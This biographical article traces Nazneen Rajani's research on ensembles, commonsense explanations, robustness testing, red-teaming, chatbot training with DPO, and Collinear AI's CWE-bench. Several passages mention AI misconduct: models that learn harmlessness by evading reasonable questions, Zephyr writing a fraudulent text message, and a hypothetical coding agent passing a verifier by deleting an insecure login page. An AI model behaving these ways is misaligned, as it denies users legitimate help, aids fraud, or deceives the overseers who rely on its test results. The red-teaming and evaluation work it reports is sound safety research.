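# Nazneen Rajani: from UT Austin to Salesforce Research, Hugging Face and Collinear AI

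## Career in outline, the doctorate at UT Austin and the years at Salesforce Research

Nazneen Fatema Rajani is a computer scientist who works on testing, explaining and improving AI models and runs Collinear AI, a company that does this for businesses. According to the short biography in her doctoral thesis, *Explainable Improved Ensembling for Natural Language and Vision* (2018), she took a first degree at BITS Pilani in Goa, India, in 2011, moved to the University of Texas at Austin in 2012 and completed a master's degree there in 2014. The thesis is dated August 2018. She then went to Salesforce Research, the research arm of the business-software company Salesforce; her papers list that affiliation in June 2019 and still in January 2021. Her next employer was Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets. Uplimit's *Nazneen Rajani*, a profile on a teaching site, gives her title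 there as Robustness Research Lead. She left in 2023 and then founded Collinear AI, according to Innovators Under 35's *Nazneen Rajani* (2024), a profile that accompanied an award.

Several terms recur throughout Rajani's career. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions or hold a conversation. Developers adapt it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples show the desired answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Red-teaming means deliberately looking for inputs that make a model behave badly, so that its developers can fix the weaknesses. Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when its inputs or users change in ways that should not matter.

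### Austin: from tweets to ensembles

Rajani's first research at Austin was about detecting new topics on Twitter. Her master's thesis, *New topic detection in microblogs and topic model evaluation using topical alignment*, supervised by the computational linguist Jason Baldridge, used topic models, which are statistical programs that sort texts into themes. Rajani compared the themes of one week's tweets with those of the week before. A theme that appeared only in the later week was likely to be new, and one that appeared only in the earlier week had probably died out. She tried three kinds of topic model, and the one that took account of both the author and the recipient of each tweet produced the most coherent themes.

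For her doctorate, she worked with Raymond Mooney on the different problem of combining several AI systems into one that outperforms them all. DARPA, the US defense research agency, funded the work. The simplest method is to let the systems vote. In stacking, a more refined method that David Wolpert proposed in 1992, another model (the combiner) learns from past examples how much weight to give each system's confidence in its answer. But confidence scores from different systems are often not comparable. An answer that one system scores at 0.9 may be less likely to be correct than one that another system scores at 0.6. The scores also don't show whether a system is good at the type of question being asked. *Stacking With Auxiliary Features*, which Rajani and Mooney published in 2017, gives the combiner more information.

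The method is easiest to follow in slot filling, the task of finding specific facts about a person, place or organization in a large set of documents. Each system returns a fact, its location in the documents and usually a confidence score.

1. Rajani and Mooney turn all the outputs into pairs of a key, such as "age of Barack Obama", and a value, such as "55". For each distinct pair they record every system's confidence. A system that did not produce the pair gets 0, and one that produced it without a confidence gets 1.
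2. They add provenance features, which measure whether the systems agree on where the answer came from. For two systems that cite the same document, this is the length of text that both cite divided by the length of text that either cites (the Jaccard coefficient). A system's score is its average overlap with the others. Systems that cite different documents have an overlap of zero.
3. They add instance features, which describe the question itself: the type of fact, and how closely the document that introduces the person resembles the one in which the system found its answer.
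4. The combiner, a support vector machine (a standard kind of classifier), takes all these numbers and accepts or rejects each pair.

Suppose three systems look for Barack Obama's age. System A answers 55 with confidence 0.7 and cites characters 100 to 119 of a news article. System B also answers 55, with confidence 0.5, and cites characters 105 to 124 of the same article. System C answers 47 with confidence 0.95, from an older article. Choosing the most confident answer would give 47. The combiner instead evaluates each answer using all three systems. For 55, the confidences are 0.7, 0.5 and 0, and the passages that A and B cite share 15 characters out of 25, an overlap of 0.6. For 47, the confidences are 0, 0 and 0.95, with no overlap. If C also did badly on ages in the training data, the combiner will probably accept 55 and reject 47. If it accepts both, it keeps the one to which it assigns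 the higher confidence, since a person has only one age. For a list, such as a person's children, it keeps every accepted value. A majority vote would also choose 55, but it would do so even if A and B had taken the number from unrelated documents.

Rajani and Mooney tried the method on three tasks. Slot filling and entity linking came from an annual competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In entity linking, a system finds mentions of people, places and organizations in English, Spanish and Chinese text and connects each to its entry in a database. They took systems that had entered in both 2015 and 2016, eight for slot filling and six for entity linking, then trained the combiner on the 2015 outputs and tested it on the 2016 outputs. The third task was object detection on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with three detectors. In this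 task, the provenance is the box that a detector draws around an object.

The results appear below. F1 combines precision (the share of the system's answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers that the system returns). Mean average precision is a comparable measure for object detection, averaged over 200 categories.

| Method | Slot filling, F1 | Entity linking, F1 | Object detection, mean average precision |
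|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking with both kinds of added feature | 0.324 | 0.662 | 0.506 |
| With provenance features only | 0.302 | 0.637 | 0.502 |
| With instance features only | 0.295 | 0.630 | 0.461 |
| Stacking without added features | 0.279 | 0.616 | 0.451 |
| Best single system | 0.260 | 0.601 | 0.434 |
| Voting | 0.206 | 0.485 | 0.366 |

Both kinds of feature helped on all three tasks. Voting did worse than the best single system on each, even though Rajani and Mooney chose the best voting threshold for it. In slot filling, the whole gain over plain stacking came from recall, which rose from 0.253 to 0.439 while precision fell from 0.311 to 0.258. The lead over the best single system in that task may be smaller than it looks, because the precision and recall published for that system, 0.265 and 0.302, would give an F1 of about 0.28 by the usual formula, not 0.260. On ImageNet, nearly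 all of the improvement came from the overlap of the boxes. The ImageNet result is also the least conclusive of the three as a comparison with the best systems of the time, because Rajani and Mooney could not obtain the competition winner's outputs and worked on validation images with detectors they could run themselves.

Systems that extract facts can cite a sentence as evidence, but neural networks that answer questions about photographs have no such sentence to cite. In *Stacking With Auxiliary Features for Visual Question Answering*, Rajani and Mooney (2018) instead used heat maps of the regions that most influenced each network's answer. They made the maps with Grad-CAM, an existing technique. An image network contains feature maps, which are grids that record where in the picture the network has detected some pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score of the chosen answer would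 change with each position of a feature map A_k, and averages this over all positions to get a weight w_k. The heat map is then H = ReLU(Σ w_k A_k), the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values set to zero. Rajani and Mooney ranked the pixels of each heat map by intensity and calculated how well the rankings agreed for each pair of networks, which gives the combiner three extra numbers when there are three networks. The idea is that two networks giving the same answer deserve more trust if they also relied on the same part of the picture.

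On the standard test questions, the best single network reached 62.56% accuracy and plain stacking 63.12%. Adding features for the type of question and answer raised this to 65.25%, and adding the words of the question and a numerical summary of the image raised it only to 65.54%. The heat maps added another 1.72 points, bringing accuracy to 67.26%, ahead of the 66.50% of the ensemble that had won the 2016 challenge using extra training data. But when Rajani and Mooney removed each group of features in turn from the full system, on a quarter of the test questions, removing the heat maps lowered accuracy least. The maps were noisy, and networks that agreed on an answer often relied on different regions of the image. The explanations did help, but it is hard to say how much.

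The thesis brought this work together. Besides using explanations to build a better ensemble, Rajani explained the ensemble itself with a weighted average of its component networks' heat maps, and she added a variant for cases in which some networks disagreed with the final answer. To test these explanations, she asked crowd workers which of two heat maps they preferred, and had them try to answer the question from a picture that was only partly uncovered, according to the map. The ensemble's explanations did better than those of the individual networks on both tests.

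### Salesforce Research: explanations in words

According to her website, Rajani worked at Salesforce with Richard Socher and Caiming Xiong on commonsense reasoning and on making language systems interpretable, and led a small team that built robust models for generating text. The best-known paper from her work on reasoning and interpretability is *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019), which used sentences instead of heat maps to explain a model's answers. It started from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that are easy for people but were then hard for machines. One is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion".

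To gather explanations for training, the researchers first showed each question, its choices and the right answer to one worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The worker highlighted the words in the question that justified the answer and wrote a short explanation, which for the hamburger question was "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Automatic checks rejected explanations that had fewer than four words or merely copied the question or a choice, and the researchers returned formulaic ones such as "this is the only option that is correct". The first version of the dataset, called Common Sense Explanations or CoS-E, covers 7,610 training and 950 development questions with three choices each. The second version, for a harder release of CommonsenseQA with five choices per question, covers 9,741 training and 1,221 development questions.

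Rajani and colleagues then developed a method called Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations (CAGE), which uses two language models. They fine-tuned the first, OpenAI's original GPT, to read a question and its answer choices and write an explanation like the human one. Training maximizes Σ log P(e_i | e_1, …, e_{i−1}, C; Θ), where e_i is the i-th word of the human explanation, C is the question with its choices, and Θ is the set of the network's adjustable weights. GPT's input doesn't include the right answer, so the method can be used on new questions. The second model, Google's BERT, is used as a classifier. It receives the question, GPT's explanation and one choice at a time, and the choice with the highest score becomes the answer. The explanation comes before the answer, as it does in later reasoning models. The researchers also tried generating the explanation after the answer, which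 they called rationalization because such an explanation only justifies a choice already made.

On the test questions of the first version, CAGE reached 64.7%, against 54.8% for the best earlier system and 95.3% for people. Part of that ten-point gain may come from the switch to BERT, since the earlier system was GPT on its own. The comparison is cleaner on the development questions, where the classifier was always BERT. BERT alone scored 63.8%, BERT with human explanations during training 65.5%, and BERT with generated explanations in both training and testing 72.6%. Accuracy rose to 89.8% when BERT also received the human explanations at test time, but the researchers called this unfair because the people who wrote the explanations knew the answers.

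One small experiment suggests that the classifier used the content of the explanations. When the researchers rewrote 50 explanations to be misleading, accuracy on those questions dropped from 60% to 30%. The evidence for explanations as a training signal was good on the three-choice version of the dataset but weak beyond it. On the harder version, with five choices, CAGE scored 55.7%, slightly below plain BERT's 56.7%. The best result, 58.2%, came from using human explanations only in training. The generated explanations often contained the right answer, but BERT still picked another choice. Transferring explanations to two other datasets, about what happens next in a video and how a short story ends, also lowered accuracy by up to 0.6 points.

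Other researchers kept using the dataset, and *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) lists both CoS-E and CAGE under commonsense question answering. But the explanations in CoS-E drew heavy criticism. In 2021 Aggarwal and colleagues released ECQA, a new set of explanations for the five-choice questions that also gives reasons against each wrong choice. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked people to compare the two sets on 120 questions. They judged that 85.8% of the ECQA explanations supplied background knowledge that helped with the question, compared with 30.0% of those in CoS-E.

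One member of the team then sorted all 1,221 development explanations in the second version of CoS-E by whether they added background knowledge and whether they gave away the answer, and three others checked a sample of 100. They found that 88.45% added no knowledge. About half of these gave away the answer, and the rest did neither, such as "This word is most relevant". Only 59 explanations, 4.83%, added knowledge without revealing the answer. Rajani and colleagues had admitted in 2019 that many explanations remained noisy after their checks, and had found that 58% of those in the first version contained the right answer. They had also found that explanations sharing no word with any answer choice still improved BERT over its baseline when it had them at test time, so leakage cannot account for all of the improvement.

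Later experiments by Sun and colleagues gave mixed results. They trained a different language model, T5, with CoS-E explanations attached to only 5% of the training questions. On the 59 questions whose explanations were informative but did not give away the answer, accuracy rose from 40.68% to 59.89% when the model received those explanations at test time. A model can evidently learn to use good explanations from a small number of mostly poor ones. But on the full set of questions, with no explanations at test time, the same training lowered accuracy from 57.00% to 53.78%. This goes against the 2019 finding that explanations help even when they are present only in training.

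Less public information is available about the text generation team. *Nazneen RAJANI*, a page in Trea's patent directory, lists Salesforce patents in her name on controlling several attributes of a summary at once and on extracting facts from a language model. The US patent office granted them in 2023 and 2024, after she had left Salesforce.

In her last large project at Salesforce for which there is a full account, Rajani turned from building models to testing them. With Karan Goel and Christopher Ré of Stanford University and others, she wrote Robustness Gym, a free toolkit that combines four kinds of test that had previously needed separate software. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) illustrates them with film reviews. A tester can look at a subpopulation, such as reviews under 50 words; transform the data, such as by swapping words for synonyms; attack the model, such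 as by adding the nonsense word "aaaabbbb" to the end of a review so that the model misclassifies it; or bring in a new evaluation set, such as reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist. The toolkit was tried for three hours on Salesforce's own commercial system for detecting sentiment. The system's developers had worried about texts that mention identity groups, but the tests found no loss of accuracy on these. Accuracy did fall by up to 18% on some topics, 6% under typing errors and paraphrase, and 5% on an outside dataset. Only one member of the sentiment team took part, and one of the toolkit's creators operated it, so the trial shows more about what the tests can find than about how easily others could run them. Tests with the toolkit also showed that commercial entity-linking services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon struggled with rare names, and that seven summarization programs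 with quite different designs made similar mistakes. Few developers were publishing such results. When Goel and colleagues collected the descriptions of all 3,301 models on Hugging Face's site in September 2020, only 197 (6.0%) gave any information about evaluation.

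## Hugging Face: red-teaming and open recipes for training chatbots

Rajani was working at Hugging Face by 2022, when her website gave her title as research scientist. In 2023 she appeared at conferences as a research lead. When the UN launched an advisory body on AI on 26 October 2023, it listed her as a member and as lead researcher at Hugging Face. She therefore left in roughly the last two months of that year.

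Her best-documented work there was with a team called H4. In *Recipe for Training Helpful Chatbots*, a Stanford CS25 lecture she gave about a week after the UN launch, she explained that the name stands for "helpful, harmless, honest, and huggy", the last after the company. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had outlined three steps for turning a language model into an assistant. First, people write example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Next, people compare the model's own answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they will prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the assistant to score well with the reward model. H4 wanted to work out an open version of these steps, starting from a language model that someone else had trained and released. The team's main paper has fourteen authors. Rajani wrote most often with her colleagues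 Lewis Tunstall, Edward Beeching and Nathan Lambert.

### The case for shared red-teaming

Rajani, Lambert and Tunstall published the blog post *Red-Teaming Large Language Models* in February 2023, early in the project. OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Hugging Face and DEFCON 31 (August 2023) on Red Teaming ChatGPT* reprints it in full. They describe red-teaming as a form of evaluation and trace the idea to military war games. As cautionary examples, they cite two Microsoft chatbots, Tay in 2016 and the later Bing chatbot known as Sydney, which they thought Microsoft had not tested thoroughly enough.

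Researchers had been running adversarial attacks on language models for years, such as the nonsense word in Robustness Gym. Red-teaming also tries to make a model fail, but its prompts read like something a user might write, while an adversarial attack may be a string of characters that means nothing to a person. The UK regulator Ofcom later gave a definition similar to the post's in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms*.

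The post also describes a trade-off between safety and usefulness. A developer could add a classifier that spots any prompt likely to produce offensive text and returns a stock reply. This would be cautious, but the model would often evade reasonable requests. Earlier studies had found that a model may similarly learn during training to be harmless simply by avoiding the question. In a conference talk, *Taming the Wild West of LLMs*, Rajani (2023) listed several problems as her own, including how to measure this trade-off and where the best available compromises lie.

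The post's main argument is that larger models can have abilities that smaller ones lacked and that nobody deliberately trained. Developers can't list these abilities in advance, so the post concludes that the only way to find them is to simulate dangerous situations, such as a model persuading someone to harm themselves or ordering chemicals online, and observe what the model does. How much a developer knows about a model's safety then depends on how good the red-teaming was. This is a good reason to do more of it, but a clean result proves little, since nobody can simulate every situation. The post also reports that people often disagree about whether an attack has succeeded. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) went further, arguing that red-teaming is valuable as a broad idea but that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

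Because red-teaming takes a lot of labor and computing, Rajani and her co-authors asked companies, universities and governments to share datasets and methods, so that even a small organization could test a model before releasing it. They listed three public datasets and noted that none covered models that write code. That August, Hugging Face was one of seven companies due to open their models to attack at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Rajani told the Stanford audience that some of this crowdsourced work resulted from the post. OODA Loop describes the event as part of a White House initiative and doesn't mention the post as a cause, so the post's influence is hard to judge. In the same lecture, Rajani said there was still no public leaderboard for red-teaming.

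### Buying human feedback

H4's first recipe got all its training data from people, as InstructGPT had. After comparing samples from three vendors, the team bought 10,000 written instructions and answers from Surge, a data-labelling company. It copied OpenAI's mix of tasks, but replaced a category labelled only "other" with questions about code. It also bought preference data, which consisted of 20,000 conversations of about four turns each, with the better of two answers marked at every turn. Each week the vendor's workers chatted with the current model and chose between its answers, and H4 retrained the model on their choices before the next week began. The data, from Surge and another labelling company, Scale AI, cost about half a million dollars in total.

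In a pilot of preference data collection with 300 prompts, Rajani disagreed with most of the vendors' ratings and suspected poor work. She then had her own team rate about 100 examples, and its members barely agreed with one another. The models were so weak in early 2023 that raters were often choosing arbitrarily between two bad answers. H4 therefore favored factual tasks for the full purchase, since it is clearer which answer is right. It also told the workers to put helpfulness ahead of honesty and harmlessness, although OpenAI's public instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Rajani said the team wanted a capable model before it started thinking about harmlessness.

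The instruction data did not clearly repay its cost either. H4 used it to fine-tune a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and compared the result with models fine-tuned on two much smaller sets, including the 1,000 examples from Meta's LIMA project. The model trained on the purchased data did slightly better on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but worse on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades. The MT-Bench score stopped improving after about 4,000 examples. Rajani noticed that H4's prompts were about half as long as those in the other two sets, but varying the length while keeping the number of examples fixed made little difference on most tests. She did not explain the discrepancy. She advised deciding on the number of examples, the mix of tasks and the lengths before paying for data, and expecting most of the benefit from the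 first few thousand good examples.

In *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, an Interconnects essay about his time at Hugging Face, Lambert wrote that the team bought data without full knowledge of, or control over, the workers' pay and conditions. He admitted that this "did not lead the conversation" because the need for an open counterpart to ChatGPT seemed so great. The team asked for only workers in the United States, at a higher price, which Lambert calls damage control. Rajani gave a different reason in her lecture, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to prefer American workers and H4 was copying their method. The two reasons are compatible, but the team still had no direct knowledge of how the vendors treated workers.

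H4 had intended to release the purchased data so that other researchers could study RLHF, but the vendors had little reason to let a customer give away what they sold. Legal negotiations slowed some releases and stopped others. Lambert thought that collecting the data in-house would probably have helped, but that the team was unlikely to have the money and time to do it.

### GPT-4 as a substitute for human raters

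By mid-2023 many developers were using GPT-4 to compare chatbots' answers, which took seconds and cost very little, and advertising the results. Hugging Face's *Can foundation models label data like humans?* (2023), by Rajani, Lambert, Beeching, Tunstall and others, tested how closely GPT-4's ratings matched people's. The team gave 327 prompts, 25 of them about code, to four open chatbots with 12 or 13 billion parameters each: Vicuna, Koala, OpenAssistant and Dolly. Workers at Scale AI and GPT-4 both compared the answers in pairs on a scale from 1 (the first is much better) to 8 (the second is much better). The team then converted the comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. In a further round they added answers written by skilled people, without telling GPT-4 which these were.

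| Source of the answers | Elo from human raters | Elo from GPT-4 | Elo from GPT-4, human answers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 1140 | 1134 | 1148 |
| Koala | 1073 | 1082 | 1097 |
| OpenAssistant | 986 | 972 | 985 |
| Human writers | – | – | 940 |
| Dolly | 802 | 812 | 824 |

In the first two columns, GPT-4 and the human raters put the models in the same order, and their ratings never differ by more than 14 points. But there were only four models, one of them much weaker than the rest, and averaging over hundreds of comparisons hides disagreement about individual answers. On individual answers, GPT-4's ratings correlated moderately at best with the human ones. The correlation was highest for brainstorming (0.60) and creative writing (0.55), and lowest for summarization (0.40) and writing code (0.33). This surprised Rajani, because creative tasks have no single right answer. The team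 attributed it to people being better at noticing factual mistakes.

GPT-4 also favored whichever answer came first. Its ratings clustered at 1 even though the team had randomized the order, while human ratings were spread fairly evenly. When the researchers added a warning about this bias to the instructions, GPT-4 favored the second answer instead, and the ranking changed. Koala led with 1105, followed by OpenAssistant with 1075 and Vicuna with 1066, although Vicuna returned to first place when the team counted near-even ratings as ties. Asking for a separate score for each answer reduced the bias substantially but did not remove it. Randomizing the order keeps the bias from favoring any particular model but doesn't make individual ratings reliable.

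GPT-4 rated the human writers 208 Elo points below Vicuna. By the usual formula, that gap means it would choose Vicuna's answer over a skilled person's about 77% of the time. One prompt asked for the genre of *Love in the Time of Cholera*. The person wrote "Fiction", and Koala wrote a paragraph that misidentified the heroine, Fermina Daza, as one of two men in love with her. GPT-4 preferred Koala's answer as strongly as the scale allowed and called it more detailed and accurate. The researchers suspected "unintentional doping", in which a judge favors models trained on text that it or a related model generated. Length is an equally good explanation, since half of the human answers had 42 tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer, and the experiment can't separate the two.

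Later research supports this caution. Bavaresco (2025) reports that models agree well with people on some tasks, such as judging whether an answer follows instructions, but inconsistently on others. It recommends checking a model judge against human ratings for each new task. Rajani encountered the same problem at Collinear in a study of difficult users.

### Zephyr-7B

H4's last major project during Rajani's time there relied much more heavily on GPT-4, which supplied the preferences used to train the chatbot as well as grading the finished version. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained Mistral 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, in three steps.

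1. They fine-tuned it on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. Their first attempt used all of them and produced a chatbot with odd capitalization that remarked on its lack of personal experience even when the question was how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalization and filtered the set down to about 200,000 conversations.
2. They took preferences from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, from different models. GPT-4 had scored every answer for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For each prompt the researchers kept the answer with the highest score as the chosen one, and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one. Always using the worst answer would have made the choice too easy.
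3. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

No person compared any answers for Zephyr. This was AI feedback, not human feedback, and the last step did not involve reinforcement learning either.

DPO removes the reward model from the process. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x without moving too far from a reference model, π_ref. The best model for that goal is π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

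Calculating Z(x) would mean adding up over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. But the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences uses only the difference between two rewards. It puts the probability that someone prefers answer y_w to answer y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that depends only on the language model itself:

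L(θ) = −E log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

In this formula, θ is the model's adjustable weights, and π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer y given prompt x. The reference π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the end of supervised fine-tuning. The chosen answer is y_w, the rejected one is y_l, and E is the average over all pairs in the dataset. Zephyr used β = 0.1.

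Suppose the prompt asks how much a company spent in total if it invested $8,000 in the first year and half as much in the second. The chosen answer is $12,000 and the rejected one is $16,000. The probability of a whole answer is tiny, so natural logarithms are easier to work with. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, which makes the wrong answer about seven times as likely as the right one. When DPO begins, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. After some training, the model gives the chosen answer −36 and the rejected one −44. The first log probability has risen by 4 and the second has fallen by 6, so the formula gives 0.1 × 4 − 0.1 × (−6) = 1.0. Since σ(1.0) is 0.731, the loss is now 0.313.

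The pair also has less effect on the model as training goes on. Rafailov and colleagues showed that each pair's influence is proportional to σ of the negative of the difference, which falls from 0.5 at the start of this example to 0.27 at the end. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong. Without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

Tunstall and colleagues then compared Zephyr with larger chatbots on two benchmarks that use GPT-4 as the judge. MT-Bench gives an average grade out of 10 for 80 two-part conversations. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of 805 questions on which a chatbot's answer beats an older OpenAI model's.

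| Model | Parameters | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7 billion | 7.34 | 90.60 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 7 billion | 6.84 | – |
| Vicuna | 33 billion | 7.12 | 88.99 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 70 billion | 6.86 | 92.66 |
| WizardLM | 70 billion | 7.71 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not public | 7.94 | 89.37 |
| Claude 2 | not public | 8.06 | 91.36 |
| GPT-4 | not public | 8.99 | 95.28 |

On MT-Bench, Zephyr beat Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size trained on a large amount of human feedback, and it came close on AlpacaEval. Zephyr scored about one point above ChatGPT on AlpacaEval, within the margin of error, and below it on MT-Bench, though Rajani told the Stanford audience that it "beat" ChatGPT. It was much weaker than the commercial models at mathematics and code.

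These scores are probably too high, because GPT-4 both chose the preferred answers used in training and graded the result. The paper acknowledges that GPT-4 is biased towards models that learned from it, as some of the same researchers had suspected earlier that year. Four multiple-choice tests avoid this bias because they need no judge. Zephyr was the best of the 7-billion-parameter models on all four, but the larger Llama 2 Chat beat it on three, including a broad test of knowledge called MMLU (69.83% to 61.44%). Zephyr scored higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods (57.44% to 44.92%).

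DPO's contribution is also less clear than the paper suggests. Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 6.64 on MT-Bench and 85.65% on AlpacaEval. One pass of DPO raised these to 7.00 and 86.07%, though the AlpacaEval gain is too small to mean much. Three passes produced the final model. DPO without supervised fine-tuning scored only 4.76 and 30.76%, partly because the model never learned the format of a conversation. The paper calls preference learning "critical" to the results, but Rajani said in her lecture that fine-tuning supplied 80 or 90% of the performance and that adding DPO was only slightly better.

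Training took two to four hours on 16 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and Rajani guessed that it cost less than $50. That leaves out the cost of making the two datasets, which others had paid for, but it was still a tiny fraction of what H4 had spent on human data. The team could also publish everything, although Rajani said that restrictions on text from commercial models meant nobody could build products on the result. In 2026, DPO is an established alternative to RLHF, covered in textbooks such as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) and reviewed in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

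Although the team's name included the word "harmless", Zephyr's training did not address safety. The paper says the work focused on helpfulness and did not consider whether the model would produce harmful text or illegal advice, because suitable synthetic data is harder to make. When the researchers asked for a fraudulent text message, the finished model wrote one and added a disclaimer. Lambert's essay describes the same priorities in all of H4's early releases. The team warned users that a model could produce harmful text but put capabilities before safety, which he thought reflected what open-source developers wanted. Tunstall and colleagues suggested that adding red-teaming examples to the DPO step would probably make the model safer. Rajani, Lambert and Tunstall had asked other researchers to help build such datasets eight months earlier.

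## Collinear AI: its founding, its business and its software-security benchmark

BounceWatch's *Collinear AI*, a company directory entry, gives 2023 as the founding year. Rajani left Hugging Face late that year, so she must have started the company almost immediately. Her co-founder, Soumyadeep Bakshi, had led AI trust and safety strategy at the consulting firm Deloitte and worked with Fortune 500 companies, according to Stackforce's *Soumyadeep Bakshi*. The directory entry lists two employees, in Mountain View, California. By September 2026 the headquarters were in nearby Sunnyvale. Wellfound's *Collinear.ai*, a recruitment page, listed 19 open positions in November 2026 and estimated that the team had grown by about 20% in a year.

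Rajani kept her seat on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence when she changed jobs. Secretary-General António Guterres had set up the body to study the technology and recommend how countries could govern it together. The UN had planned for up to 32 experts, but its first list has 39 names, most of them officials or academics. Rajani was one of five people listed under a technology company, and the other four came from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. A later UN page, *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, gives her title as founder and chief executive of Collinear AI.

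The body's final report was due in 2024. One of its recommendations was an international scientific panel to supply impartial knowledge about AI, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The UN General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, and Guterres then proposed 40 experts as members. The body made its recommendations jointly, so they are not evidence of Rajani's own views.

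### From customized models to simulated workplaces

Collinear's first business followed directly from Rajani's work on open chatbots at Hugging Face. Her UN biography says the company aimed to speed up businesses' adoption of open-source language models. *Collinear AI*, an early profile of the company in the job directory Welcome to the Jungle, says businesses were held back because ready-made AI products gave inconsistent and sometimes unsafe answers, which annoyed customers. Collinear offered to align a model with the values of each business using it. For example, a bank might want its assistant to decline to give investment advice, while a brokerage might want its assistant to provide it.

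By 2026 Collinear was selling a quite different product. *Collinear AI*, a profile on Simplify, another job directory, describes "simulation labs" for agents, which are language models that act over many steps using tools such as databases or code. Inside a lab, the agent works with the kinds of software interface a real company has. Simulated users push back and change their minds, and some tasks are ambiguous, as they often are at work. At the end, a program called a verifier checks whether the agent did the task correctly and gives a score.

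A developer can use the same lab to test an agent, recording only its scores, or to train it. In training, the agent attempts each task many times, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to repeat the sequences of actions that satisfied the verifier. Collinear also sells records of such attempts, with the verifier's scores, as training data. Collinear originally pitched to companies that wanted to use a model, but its product list in November 2026 was for "frontier teams, researchers, and AI model builders". Simplify says that Collinear works with leading AI labs and with teams at ServiceNow, IBM, Zoho and the Saudi AI company HUMAIN, but doesn't specify what each buys.

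In between, Collinear published CatAttack, a study of irrelevant sentences that mislead reasoning models, and TraitBasis, a method for simulating difficult users. Both were ways of finding failures, and TraitBasis also provides simulated users, which a simulated workplace needs. Verifiers avoid the disagreements between human raters that Rajani had run into at Hugging Face, since a program returns the same result every time. That probably made the new business attractive, although a verifier can only check what its programmers thought to include.

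### CWE-bench

The most public example of this approach is CWE-bench, which Collinear AI (2026) launched on 2 September to test whether coding agents can repair insecure software. CWE stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalog of software flaw types maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organization. The first version had 100 tasks, which covered 54 of these types and all ten categories in the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of web application security risks.

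For each task, the agent receives the code of a real open-source project and must find and fix the weakness in it. The verifier then checks that the weakness is gone and that the software still does what its legitimate users need. Without the second check, an agent could, for example, pass by deleting an insecure login page.

One task, involving access tokens, shows how demanding the first check is. These tokens are digital passes that let someone stay logged in. Software must revoke a token when its owner should no longer have access, which may happen by several routes. Suppose an application should revoke tokens when a user logs out, changes a password or leaves a shared workspace, but does so in none of these cases. If the public description of the flaw mentions only the first two, an agent that relies on it will leave former members able to read the workspace. In the real task, three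 of four leading agents fixed the documented routes but missed a newly introduced one, so they got no credit.

In the announcement, Rajani argued that the models don't fail for lack of knowledge. They have already learned about the vulnerabilities, she said, and the projects' code is in their training data, "but the leading model still scores less than 50%". She called cybersecurity "one of the toughest remaining hill climbs in coding" and said the benchmark would show developers what to improve. The token example fits her argument, since the agents recognized the familiar version of the flaw but did not work out where else it occurred. But a low overall score could also have other causes, because a single pass rate doesn't distinguish between overlooking a flaw, repairing it badly and breaking something else. Rajani also overstated the benchmark's scope when she said that CWE-bench applies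 "all known vulnerabilities", since it covers 54 types and the company plans to extend it.

Anthropic's Fable 5 was the top-scoring agent, passing 47% of the tasks at its maximum reasoning setting, measured by pass@1, the success rate when a model gets one attempt. If the 100 tasks are treated as a random sample of possible tasks, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Collinear's statement that no agent repaired a majority is true of these tasks, but Fable 5 might repair slightly more than half of a larger set.

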